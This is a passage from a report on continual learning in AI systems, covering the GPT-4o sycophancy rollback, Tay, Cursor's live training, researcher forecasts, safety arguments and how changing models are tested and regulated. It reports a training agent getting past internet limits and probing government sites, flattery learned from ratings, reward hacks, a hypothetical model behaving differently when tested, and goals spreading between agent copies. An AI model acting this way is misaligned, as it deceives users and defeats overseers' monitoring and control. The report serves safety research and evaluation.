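SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. The report covers the name, the interface and the choice of models, but not whether the five-hour cycle continues.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

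The best-documented failure involving user feedback came from an ordinary batch update. OpenAI trained, tested and released a new version of GPT-4o, which was the default model in ChatGPT at the time. The model's weights did not change while people used it, but the case is relevant to continual learning because the training used ratings from ChatGPT's users.

The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

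| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | All users have the update |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and late that night changes its standing instructions to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
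| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed explanation |

That explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), names several possible causes. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of the training data, among other things. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

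Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that look fine separately can together lead a model to prefer flattery. Suppose the original reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.3 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.12 points towards flattery. After any one change, the honest reply still leads by 0.18. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.06. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

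OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Its standard tests of skills and behaviour generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it. Managers chose the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions and released the model, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

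The A/B test was less independent of the model's training than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly on ratings should get good ratings, even if it has learned to flatter. The result fits the simulated studies, in which harmful behaviour could raise average approval and leave scores on standard tests unchanged. In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is similar to using delayed ratings as in *RLHS*.

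OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and an additional trial phase with volunteers. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B test results look good.

Two days of monitoring were enough to recognise the problem, and a previous version was available to restore. Continuous updates would make both detection and rollback harder. A service that released a new version every five hours would go through nine or ten in two days, and each might be only slightly more flattering than the last. Engineers would then have to work out how many versions to roll back.

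### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a common example of the dangers of learning from the public, but it provides little good evidence about how such learning works. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and other abusive messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability that the company had overlooked.

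Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, and Microsoft has not published a technical account of how Tay learned. News reports at the time found that some of the worst posts were messages that users had told Tay to repeat. Repeating a message involves no learning. Other offensive posts were not simple repetition, but they could have come from stored text, changed weights or material in the system from the start. The case does show that strangers will quickly try to corrupt a public chatbot.

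### Harm before release

In the cases so far, people encountered a model only after its release, but agents with access to tools can affect the outside world during training. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links the pause to incidents over the summer in which the company's agents probed US government websites.

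None of these reports suggests that the agents were learning from customers. But the incidents weaken one argument for separating training from use, that developers can find and correct bad behaviour before it affects anyone. This is true only if the training environment is properly closed off, because freezing and testing a model before release doesn't protect against what the model does before it is frozen.

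Some of this risk is inherent in live training, because real people use every unfinished version. With Tab, the worst likely result of a bad training step is an irritating suggestion. Composer can run commands on a user's computer, so a bad step could do more damage, and rolling back the model would not restore the user's files.

### What is on the market at the end of 2026

The situation that Wilf-Townsend described in December 2025 seems unchanged a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not announced a general model whose weights change continuously as people use it. But companies do not announce everything. For example, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively told users about the April 2025 update because it expected the effects to be subtle.

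The large companies' products learn from users through stored memory. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. First Person Labs, the start-up in the title, hopes to make models more personal than these products.

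Methods that change a general model's weights during use are still confined to research. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Google's Hope, the architecture with blocks that update at different speeds, as a prototype. In the article, IBM architect Gabe Goodhart says that modern AI "relies on static weights to build trust", because people expect a system that worked yesterday to work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, which he sees as a problem for security and consistency.

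Experiments with direct editing of a model's weights are also at an early stage. The Rio Times mentions a November 2026 blog post by Takehi, Khattab and colleagues at MIT, in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The test involved no users.

Several start-ups sell learning systems to other companies. Trajectory, which launched in May 2026, adapts an open model to each client and periodically retrains it on failures from daily use. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) gives the example of Decagon, whose virtual assistants answer customers' questions. Trajectory uses the conversations that an assistant had to pass to a human to reduce similar failures.

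A transfer to a human is a convenient but ambiguous signal, because a model could reduce transfers either by solving more problems or by keeping customers who need a human from reaching one. To tell the difference, Decagon would have to check whether the customer's problem was solved. Infobae notes that success is harder to measure in fields such as customer service than in programming.

Trajectory has since raised another $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, though the funding is not evidence that the models improve. The company's platform lets lawyers, doctors and other specialists define what counts as a good answer. Michael Elabd, one of the founders, argues that this human involvement makes its method safer than AI systems that improve themselves without supervision. This is plausible because an expert can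 spot errors that an ordinary user would reward.

Engram instead builds a trained memory for each customer from the customer's own material. The company was eight months old when it announced $98 million in funding in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). When a language model reads a document, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. In Engram's launch statement (Engram, 2026), co-founder Sabri Eyuboglu says these results can exceed 100 gigabytes for a 70,000-word contract, about 250,000 times the size of the file.

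Engram builds on an earlier method called Cartridges. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* explains that a model practises on artificial conversations about a collection of documents, and training compresses what it needs into a small store. The model can then use the store to answer questions without rereading the whole collection. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Jessy Lin says the product is meant for workplaces where people build up a lot of material over a long time.

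Engram claims that its models match or beat the leading ones while using, in the best case, one-hundredth of the tokens. When AI Engineer described Engram's work, its projects with Notion, which makes workplace software, and Harvey, a legal AI company, were still in development, and its work with Microsoft 365 was a pilot. Its models learn mainly from documents, so their results would be weak evidence about the risks of learning from approval.

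| Product | What changes | Who is affected | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude Code | Stored memory | One user | In general use |
| Composer | All the weights of a shared model | All users of the model | In general use, with updates as often as every five hours in March |
| Trajectory | The weights of an open model | One client company | In use by clients |
| Engram | A compact trained memory | One client company | Pilots and development |

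### How much these reports can prove

The GPT-4o update showed that a large company can run its usual tests, get good results and still release a model that it has to withdraw within days. This one incident does not prove that the ratings caused the problem. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the model, each trained with one of the changes left out, and its explanation describes no such comparison.

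One incident also cannot show how often such failures happen. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If the April update was one of the five and the only failure, the failure rate was 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. A long run without failures also leaves some doubt. Suppose a service makes 430 updates in three months and none causes serious harm. If the updates are independent and the company would notice any harm, the risk per update is probably below 0.7%. At that rate, a full year of updates could still cause 12 serious failures.

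Companies also choose what to publish. An admission of failure deserves more trust than a claim of success because it goes against the company's interest, so the accounts of Composer's reward hacks and GPT-4o's flattery are more convincing than the percentages in a product announcement. However, a company can admit only the failures it has found. Cursor's two hacks showed up in numbers its engineers could watch, and a hack that left those numbers unchanged would not appear in any report.

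A/B tests compare versions fairly, but most are too short to detect slow changes. To learn whether months of live training help people, a company could keep a random group of users on the original frozen model and compare them with other users on outcomes that the reward does not include. For example, Cursor could count the bugs in finished software, and Decagon could count the customers who call back about the same problem.

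## What researchers expect and dispute

Researchers disagree about whether AI needs continual learning, how soon it will work well, and whether it would make AI safer or more dangerous. Most of their claims are opinions and forecasts, and experiments have tested a few, often only indirectly.

### Whether AI has to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to useful AI. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his programme. He rated their work five out of ten and complained mainly that it did not improve with practice, as a human editor's would. When he corrected a model's first paragraphs of an essay, its later suggestions improved, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session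 ended. Patel compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes about it.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, took a similar view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He pointed out that people start work with basic skills and little knowledge, and learn the rest as they go. He imagines releasing an AI like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old, which could learn any profession but would not yet know one. The release plan would include learning by trial and error in use.

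Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could do most of what people want without continual learning. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that broad training and long contexts might be enough, and that programmers rarely complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that programming is a special case, because the existing code records much of what a new employee has to learn. Amodei saw this as support for his view, since the model had learned from its context what might take a person six months. They disagree largely about how much of the knowledge in other jobs a model could pick up by reading. For video editing, Amodei suggested that an AI could study past edits and audience reactions and ask the staff questions.

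In a reply to Patel's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does. He thought the difference was one of degree, since current models evaluate their own work less reliably than humans and learn less from each example. He also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks if a company offered it as an easy-to-use feature.

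Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue for a different architecture. They object that engineers now do much of the work of learning for a model, by collecting its data, choosing its rewards and rebuilding it when conditions change. Their design has three parts:

- System A learns by observing, as a language model does when it predicts text.
- System B learns by acting and seeing the results.
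- System M chooses the data and decides when to observe and when to act.

An outer process modelled on evolution would train System M over many simulated lifetimes. The Indian Express article *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* notes that this would take enormous computing power, and that systems which adapt on their own could behave in unexpected ways. The paper proposing the design is a roadmap, so it doesn't show that the complete design would work or that language models cannot reach the same goal.

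Specialists also disagree about how hard it is to prevent forgetting. Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, says forgetting has become less of a problem because large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks. The publication Transformer, however, mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* and credits the ideas behind continual backpropagation with making it so. Sutton has a company to promote, and the experiments by Dohare and colleagues tested whether that method keeps networks able to learn, not whether they remember old tasks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less.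 He thinks a model with human-level learning would also have to gather its own data and work out which problem it was trying to solve.

### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. Patel was more cautious. In a Dwarkesh Podcast post of December 2025, he predicted early versions in 2026 and human-level learning five to ten years later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected written skills and context to be good enough.

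| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Douglas, December 2025: continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not met if it requires changing weights, since no large company has announced a general model that learns this way from everyday use |
| Patel, December 2025: laboratories release something in 2026 that they call continual learning | Met only loosely, because Google published research methods but announced no product that uses them |
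| Mowshowitz, February 2026: skills and context prove good enough, and this becomes clear within the year | Disputed, although stored memory is now common in products |
| Amodei, early 2026: a "good chance" of a solution within one or two years | Still open |

None of these forecasts defined success precisely, so the verdict depends partly on whether stored memory counts.

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of the same ability by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. He also expected a cruder stage in early 2027, when companies would fine-tune models every week and then every day, partly on data from real work. By March 2026 Cursor had already exceeded that frequency with Composer's five-hour cycle, but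 Composer is a coding agent rather than a general model.

Patel expects large effects if his standard is met, because copies of one model could learn different jobs and combine what they learned. Greenblatt replies that this would happen more slowly if learning from few examples takes a lot of computation.

### How an agent's goals might change after release

Amodei has also given a safety argument against continual learning. In an interview in February 2026, he said that a model with fixed weights is like the same person in every conversation, which makes it easier to keep the model aligned with the goals its developers intended. He suggested that doing without continual learning might be one way to keep AI safe.

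*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) examines this danger. The post, the third in a sequence about language-model agents on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that the risks depend heavily on whether updates are bounded and legible. Bounded updates limit how much an agent can differ from the version its developers tested. Legible updates are ones people can read, such as notes in plain English. An update can have one property without the other. A tightly limited change to the weights may be impossible to read, and an unlimited collection of readable notes can transform an agent's behaviour.

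The post's simplest concern is that nobody curates the training an agent gets while in use. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent that keeps learning after release gets better at whatever its job rewards. The post compares this agent to people who become less honest about their time because they are paid by the hour, or more manipulative because they work in sales. It also cites the model that Wang and colleagues trained to help a simulated student hide the use of AI.

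This concern has the most experimental support, from Williams and colleagues' work on manipulative chatbots and the research on emergent misalignment, but neither shows how often ordinary jobs would have the same effect. Bounded updates would limit how much a job could change an agent. If updates were legible, a reviewer might find and delete a note such as "do not mention failed bookings".

Goals might also change through the agent's own reasoning. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "value systematization" for reinterpreting several values as examples of one simpler, broader value. Suppose an assistant has learned to be honest, protect privacy and warn people of danger. It might conclude that all three are ways of preventing harm, and then start lying whenever it expects a lie to prevent harm. Ngo suggests that conflicting goals, unfamiliar situations or new discoveries could prompt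 such reasoning. An agent without memory would lose the conclusion when the session ended, but a continual learner could save it and act on it for months.

An agent might never change its main goals by reflecting on them. It might reflect only on how to achieve them, or its safety training might survive reflection. Some changes could be improvements, as when a person extends moral concern to animals. The post has no experiment showing that a deployed agent has changed its main goals this way. The sequence proposes training a model to follow different goals in different contexts, then putting it in situations where the goals conflict to see what it concludes. Legible updates would give a monitor a chance to notice a new goal in the agent's notes or reasoning, and bounded updates should let the original training keep more of its influence.

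Goals could also spread from one copy of an agent to another through shared memory or shared weight updates. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a desire for long-term influence would spread especially well, because an agent with that desire has a reason to pass it on. Suppose one note in 1,000 in the shared memory encourages agents to copy it, so that such notes multiply 10% faster each week than others. They would make up half of the memory after about 73 weeks. If reviewers could recognise these notes and delete a tenth of them each week, their share would slowly fall instead.

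The evidence for this kind of spread is indirect so far. The post describes chatbot characters that persuaded users to share prompts that bring out the same character in other conversations. Agents that work on the same project and read the same instruction file already have a more direct channel. Legible memory has a drawback here, because an agent can copy text files more easily than its weights. The post still describes unreadable shared memory as the greater danger, since people would struggle to detect what was spreading. Bounds would limit how much a harmful note could change each copy, but not how many copies it reached.

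### Losing the last word

Safety training and testing currently come after a model has learned most of its abilities, which gives safety measures what the post calls a last-mover advantage. An agent that learns in use keeps changing after testing, so its test results become less informative. Limiting how far updates can change the agent keeps it closer to the version that passed, and memories that people can read let testers see what has changed.

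Filtering data before pretraining could also become less useful. Developers can leave out material that would help someone build a weapon, for example, but a continual learner could acquire it later. An attacker could supply it in small, harmless-looking pieces over many conversations, whereas a company that sells fine-tuning can check a customer's whole dataset at once. The post cites a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues in which pretraining filters were the strongest defence against harmful fine-tuning, but they might not hold for an agent that keeps learning. If updates were legible, a second filter could check what the agent had kept. Bounded updates might leave too little room to relearn a large subject, but a short dangerous recipe could still fit.

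Chan makes a broader version of this argument about alignment methods. She points out that reinforcement learning after pretraining is a large and expensive stage, and says developers cannot repeat it for a model that changes constantly. In one of her hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

Her conclusion is convincing for that scenario but too strong for a shared model with fewer updates. Cursor repeats reinforcement learning on Composer every five hours, and Alssum and colleagues preserved most refusals by replaying a few hundred safety examples. The post suggests a similar remedy. Before each daily release, developers could add a small amount of character training, meant to give a model stable good values, so that their training comes last in each cycle. They cannot do this for an agent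 that updates itself immediately.

Experiments on fine-tuning support Chan's main point that alignment can weaken when weights change. She mentions the loss of refusals after harmless training, and work by Jack Morris, who turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b back into something like an untuned model by training it on a small collection of web text. Her proposed answer draws on the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who described beliefs as a web in which experience changes the edges more easily than the centre. A model might likewise keep its central values stable while it updates facts and skills. Chan asks whether replay or elastic weight consolidation could protect those values, but nobody yet knows whether a network's values can be separated from its other knowledge.

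Companies may also reject tight limits on learning. If Byrnes is right that new concepts require changes to the weights, an agent whose learning is restricted to readable notes could do much office work but might fail at original mathematics or cancer research. According to the post, companies will probably use their least restricted agents internally and sell tested snapshots to the public. This arrangement would protect customers better than staff, and it might not last if an open model with unrestricted learning proved much more capable.

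### The case for correcting errors in use

Continual learning could also make AI safer. If an agent misbehaves in a situation its developers had not foreseen, they could train it to behave better there instead of waiting for the next model. In his conversation with Sutskever, Patel compares this with aircraft and Linux, which became more reliable because people used them and fixed the faults they found. Sutskever now thinks gradual release is more important than he once did, partly because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI before they see it.

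The comparison with aircraft supports learning from use, but not necessarily updating a model immediately. After a crash, engineers investigate, change the design and test it before airlines fly the new version. The equivalent for AI is to release a series of checkpoints, each tested before deployment.

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, described when continued training would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour over a long period counts, and developers can collect new data and retrain well within that period. A model that fails on a new kind of request then does little damage before training corrects it. Developers still need a reward that reflects what people want, but they don't need a model that behaves well in every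 situation from the start. The argument resembles the regret guarantee in online learning, which covers only total loss.

For example, suppose an agent does 100,000 jobs a day, and an update causes a new mistake in one job out of every 1,000. The agent makes about 200 of these mistakes if the company takes two days to correct the problem, and about 21 if it takes five hours. If each mistake costs $20, faster correction reduces the cost from $4,000 to about $420, and the company can afford either amount. But if one mistake in 100 destroys a customer's only copy of some data, there is still about a 19% chance of at least one such loss in the first five hours. Faster training reduces the number of these losses, but it cannot recover the data.

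Some existing systems come close to meeting the condition. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from Cursor's Tab, and hospital staff can usually manage one poor forecast of admissions if they can add beds. A chatbot that encourages someone to take drugs does not meet it, even if its average advice is excellent. The GPT-4o update falls in between, because OpenAI could restore the old model within days but could not reverse the impulsive decisions some users may have made in the meantime.

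Keeping the stakes low is even harder with agents that have wide access to computers. Christiano's condition rules out systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Developers cannot assume that restrictions will hold, since the OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training. They can make the condition easier to meet by keeping backups, limiting permissions and requiring approval for payments or deletions. An agent can then learn from small errors with fewer chances to make large ones.

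Even when every error is small, somebody has to notice it and correct it. The users in Williams and colleagues' experiments often rewarded harmful replies instead. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that companies would choose good rewards. According to Transformer, he compares continual learning to social media feeds that adapt to each user, and would rather it not be offered to the public under present commercial incentives.

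Correction has some experimental support, since Dubiński and colleagues reduced hidden misalignment by training on good conversations. But that was one round of deliberate training, which doesn't show that a stream of users' corrections would work as well. According to the LessWrong post, a method that teaches new skills efficiently may also be less good at teaching values.

According to the post, readable memories could also let a monitor inspect what an agent has learned as well as what it does, and help an honest agent remember its past actions and explain them better. Current systems may have discarded the relevant reasoning by the time someone asks.

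If 1,000 agents each wrote 2,000 words of notes a day, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 133 hours to read one day's output. Companies would therefore have to rely on automated monitors and samples, and also check that the notes really explain what the agents do.

### A small survey of safety researchers

Ten AI safety researchers responded to a request for their views on an earlier draft of the arguments in the LessWrong sequence. One did not want their answers published. The five named respondents included Mallen, whose argument about the spread of goals appears in the sequence, and Nikola Jurkovic of METR, which measures AI capabilities. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

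| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is widespread use of continual-learning agents within three years? | 5 of 7 said below 50%, including 3 who said below 30% |
| How likely is it that the first transformative AI systems will be continual learners? | 4 of 6 said above 50%, including 3 who said above 70% |
| Will continual-learning agents based on language models reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 expected this |
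| Will reflection cause significant goal drift in early transformative agents? | 3 of 7 expected this |
| Will continual learning give attackers more opportunities for harmful fine-tuning? | Everyone who answered expected this |

The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do, without human help, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or earn more than half of all wages. The most useful result is that most respondents accepted that agents would think about their goals, but fewer than half of those who answered expected this to change the goals of early systems much.

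The sequence describes its survey as low-effort, and the sample is too small to show what the field believes. Even if the seven people who answered the question on goal drift were a random sample, the share of the field that expects it could be anywhere from 10% to 82%. Respondents also reacted to arguments the team had written, which may have influenced their answers. They still disagreed widely, with estimates on each of the three forecasting questions spread over 70 percentage points.

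Some of the disagreement came from the definition. Two respondents read the draft definition as requiring changes to the weights, which would exclude an agent that writes new skills for itself. One person gave a 40% chance of widespread use within three years, but would have given 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another thought continual learning might be closer than the sequence implied, because agents inside AI companies may already share a great deal through code and files of written skills.

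## How changing systems are tested and regulated

Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested, so developers who let a model keep learning after deployment must repeat the tests or limit how far it can change. For some products, regulators in the United States and the European Union can now also approve certain changes in advance.

### Why an evaluation expires

A government institute that tests a model before release assumes that users will get the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an evaluation of a model that keeps learning has a "half-life", because each interaction may make the model less like the one the institute tested.

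Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware in its release tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting those flaws. Many people who object to a refusal also have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from their satisfaction may start giving in to anyone who objects. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one than with ordinary users.

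These scenarios are hypothetical, although the second resembles what happened when Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated ratings.

Chan warns that repeated evaluation could also cause a model to overfit to the tests, especially if the test conversations are added to its training data. Developers can avoid much of this by testing a copy with learning switched off and keeping its conversations out of the training data. They still need new questions from time to time, for the same reason that they keep a test set separate from the validation set.

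### The arithmetic of a five-hour cycle

Composer's five-hour release cycle could produce about 1,750 checkpoints a year. A two-week evaluation would finish after the company had released about 67 newer versions. Testers who ran these evaluations back to back would examine 26 checkpoints a year, or 1.5% of the total.

Automatic tests are fast enough to cover every checkpoint, but they raise false alarms. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of harmless versions would do so about 88 times a year. With 20 such independent tests, 64% of harmless versions, or about 1,120 a year, would fail at least one. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

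A test can also miss a slow decline. Suppose the company accepts a drop of up to 0.1 percentage points from one version to the next. After 100 releases, or just under three weeks, the model could be 10 points worse without failing the test. Comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as the last fully evaluated checkpoint, would reveal the accumulated loss.

A fixed reference also makes false alarms easier to reduce. Suppose the reference answers 90% of questions correctly, and the company tests each new version on 10,000 fresh questions. Chance typically moves the score by about 0.3 points. The table shows two alarm settings for a model that loses 0.1 points per release.

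| Fall that triggers an alarm | False alarms a year | Time until the decline reaches that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 points | 88 | 5 releases, about one day |
| 0.93 points | 2 | 10 releases, about two days |

Waiting one more day would eliminate almost all the false alarms. The delay is worthwhile if the model suggests code, but less so if one bad answer could cause serious harm.

The reference also needs some updating. A model that has learned the name of a new prime minister should answer differently from an older model. Developers can revise factual questions as the world changes while keeping the questions about refusals and honesty the same.

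### Which safeguards companies already use

Developers can combine several safeguards, though some exist only as proposals for general-purpose AI.

| Measure | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | The developer releases only checkpoints that pass a set of tests | In use at Cursor and GitHub |
| Staged rollout | Staff or a small share of users try the new version first | In use at GitHub and OpenAI |
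| Rollback | The developer restores an earlier checkpoint after a failure | In use; OpenAI did this with GPT-4o |
| Fixed reference | Testers compare every version with the same earlier one | US device law contains a form of it; a proposal for AI agents |
| Update log | The developer records what changed in each version and why | US rules require change records for medical devices; a proposal for general models |
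| Drift limit | The system stops learning, or testers re-evaluate it, after it has moved a set distance | A proposal for general models |
| Repeated audit | Outside testers return regularly or have permanent access | A proposal for models that learn in use |
| Trajectory evaluation | Testers study how the system may change as it learns | A proposal |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes mandatory update logs so that investigators can work out whether a harmful behaviour came from the original training or from later learning. Logs are more useful if the developer also saves the checkpoints. If a harmful behaviour appeared somewhere in the last 67 versions and then persisted, engineers could find the first faulty version in at most seven tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that cannot contain the change, and repeating.

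A drift limit needs a measure of how much the model has changed. Developers could count changed answers to a fixed set of questions, or measure the divergence between the old and new probabilities or how far the weights have moved. None of these measures directly shows how harmful a change is. The fragile models built by Bakman and colleagues went from safe to harmful in a single training step, so a drift limit should trigger new tests rather than replace them.

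The usual statistical tests for drift can also miss important changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that consistently approves 73% of credit applications but has begun to approve them for different reasons, which a fraudster could exploit. The approval rate alone would not reveal the change. Given the same 1,000 applications, two versions of the agent could each approve 730 and still disagree about as many as 540. Comparing individual decisions would reveal that disagreement, but not a change in reasoning that has yet to affect any decision.

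*Recursive Governance* proposes using a separate frozen model to convert an agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers, then looking for a sustained shift in them. It acknowledges that written reasoning may not match what actually drives the agent, so a stable result does not prove that the agent is unchanged. *Layered Mutability* (2026) adds that reviewers who approve one edit at a time can miss the combined effect of many edits. It recommends recording a baseline profile of the agent's behaviour, regularly comparing later behaviour with it, and basing alerts on the total change.

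Another possibility is to inspect the network itself. The Oxford article compares ordinary evaluation to a driving test for a car that later rebuilds its own engine, and suggests checking whether the brakes are still connected. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, software could check those features after every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. The article says the tools for this do not exist, because current methods describe a fixed network and researchers cannot yet reliably follow a feature through training.

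Chan lists some methods that need fewer resources and might still work. Classifiers can screen requests and replies during use, and small probes can read the network's internal activity with a fraction of the compute a classifier needs. Metamorphic testing checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way day and night, even if the laws have changed since its training. Testers can check this without knowing the current law, but a car that broke the same law day and night would pass. Chan also notes that nobody has applied these methods to continual learning.

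### Evaluating trajectories

Frequent tests are practical for one shared model, but not for a million assistants that each learn from a different user. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes studying the paths that a system's behaviour can take as it learns, including changes within a single conversation, in stored memory and in weights. Fazl Barez co-wrote this paper and wrote the Oxford article, so the two works are not independent.

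Their proposal has two parts. Before release, testers would put copies of the system through long series of interactions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some copies would receive inputs chosen by the testers, including attacks. Others would talk to simulated users who react to their replies, and a third group would choose their own next steps. At regular intervals, the testers would switch off learning, measure each copy's abilities and habits, and then let it continue. This would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how easily.

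After release, a predictive monitor would estimate how each user's copy was likely to change. Its training data would come from the sandbox and would record a copy's state at one moment, the interactions that followed and the test results afterwards. A monitor might, for example, predict that an assistant will stop refusing certain requests within 20 sessions, giving the developer time to intervene. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) similarly proposes running a simulated counterpart of the deployed agent in a sandbox to give early warning of changes in behaviour.

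Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two serious obstacles. The first is chaos, the sensitivity to small differences that also limits weather forecasts. If two copies of an assistant differ by 0.1% on some measure and the difference doubles every ten sessions, it will grow about a thousandfold in 100 sessions, and the copies will have little in common. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about 33 sessions.

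The second obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and its early experience determines which one it settles into. Sandbox tests might find only the harmless ones. If 300 simulated histories all end well, the true share that end badly could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 people in a service with a million users. Even this estimate holds only if the simulated histories resemble real ones, and simulated users are often too cooperative. Attackers would also search for the histories that the testers missed.

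Developers could choose designs that make forecasting easier, such as contractive systems, in which each update shrinks the difference between two copies that receive the same input. If the difference shrinks by 10% each time, about 1% remains after 44 updates. But the effect of any single lesson fades at the same rate unless the lesson is repeated. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, and adding circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict the result.

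The paper argues for a research programme and reports no test of a complete system. Its best supporting example is a study by Bigelow and colleagues, who predicted how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence built up within a conversation. Forecasting months of weight changes is much harder. The paper acknowledges that chaos might be unavoidable in general-purpose systems, and argues that experiments on today's systems with memory are the way to find out.

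### Planned changes to medical devices

Medicine already has a legal procedure for products that change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes usually need a new submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress authorized such plans by law in December 2022.

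FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking the FDA again, as long as it follows the protocol. The August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three parts. Manufacturers are legally required to follow the law behind the guidance but not the guidance itself.

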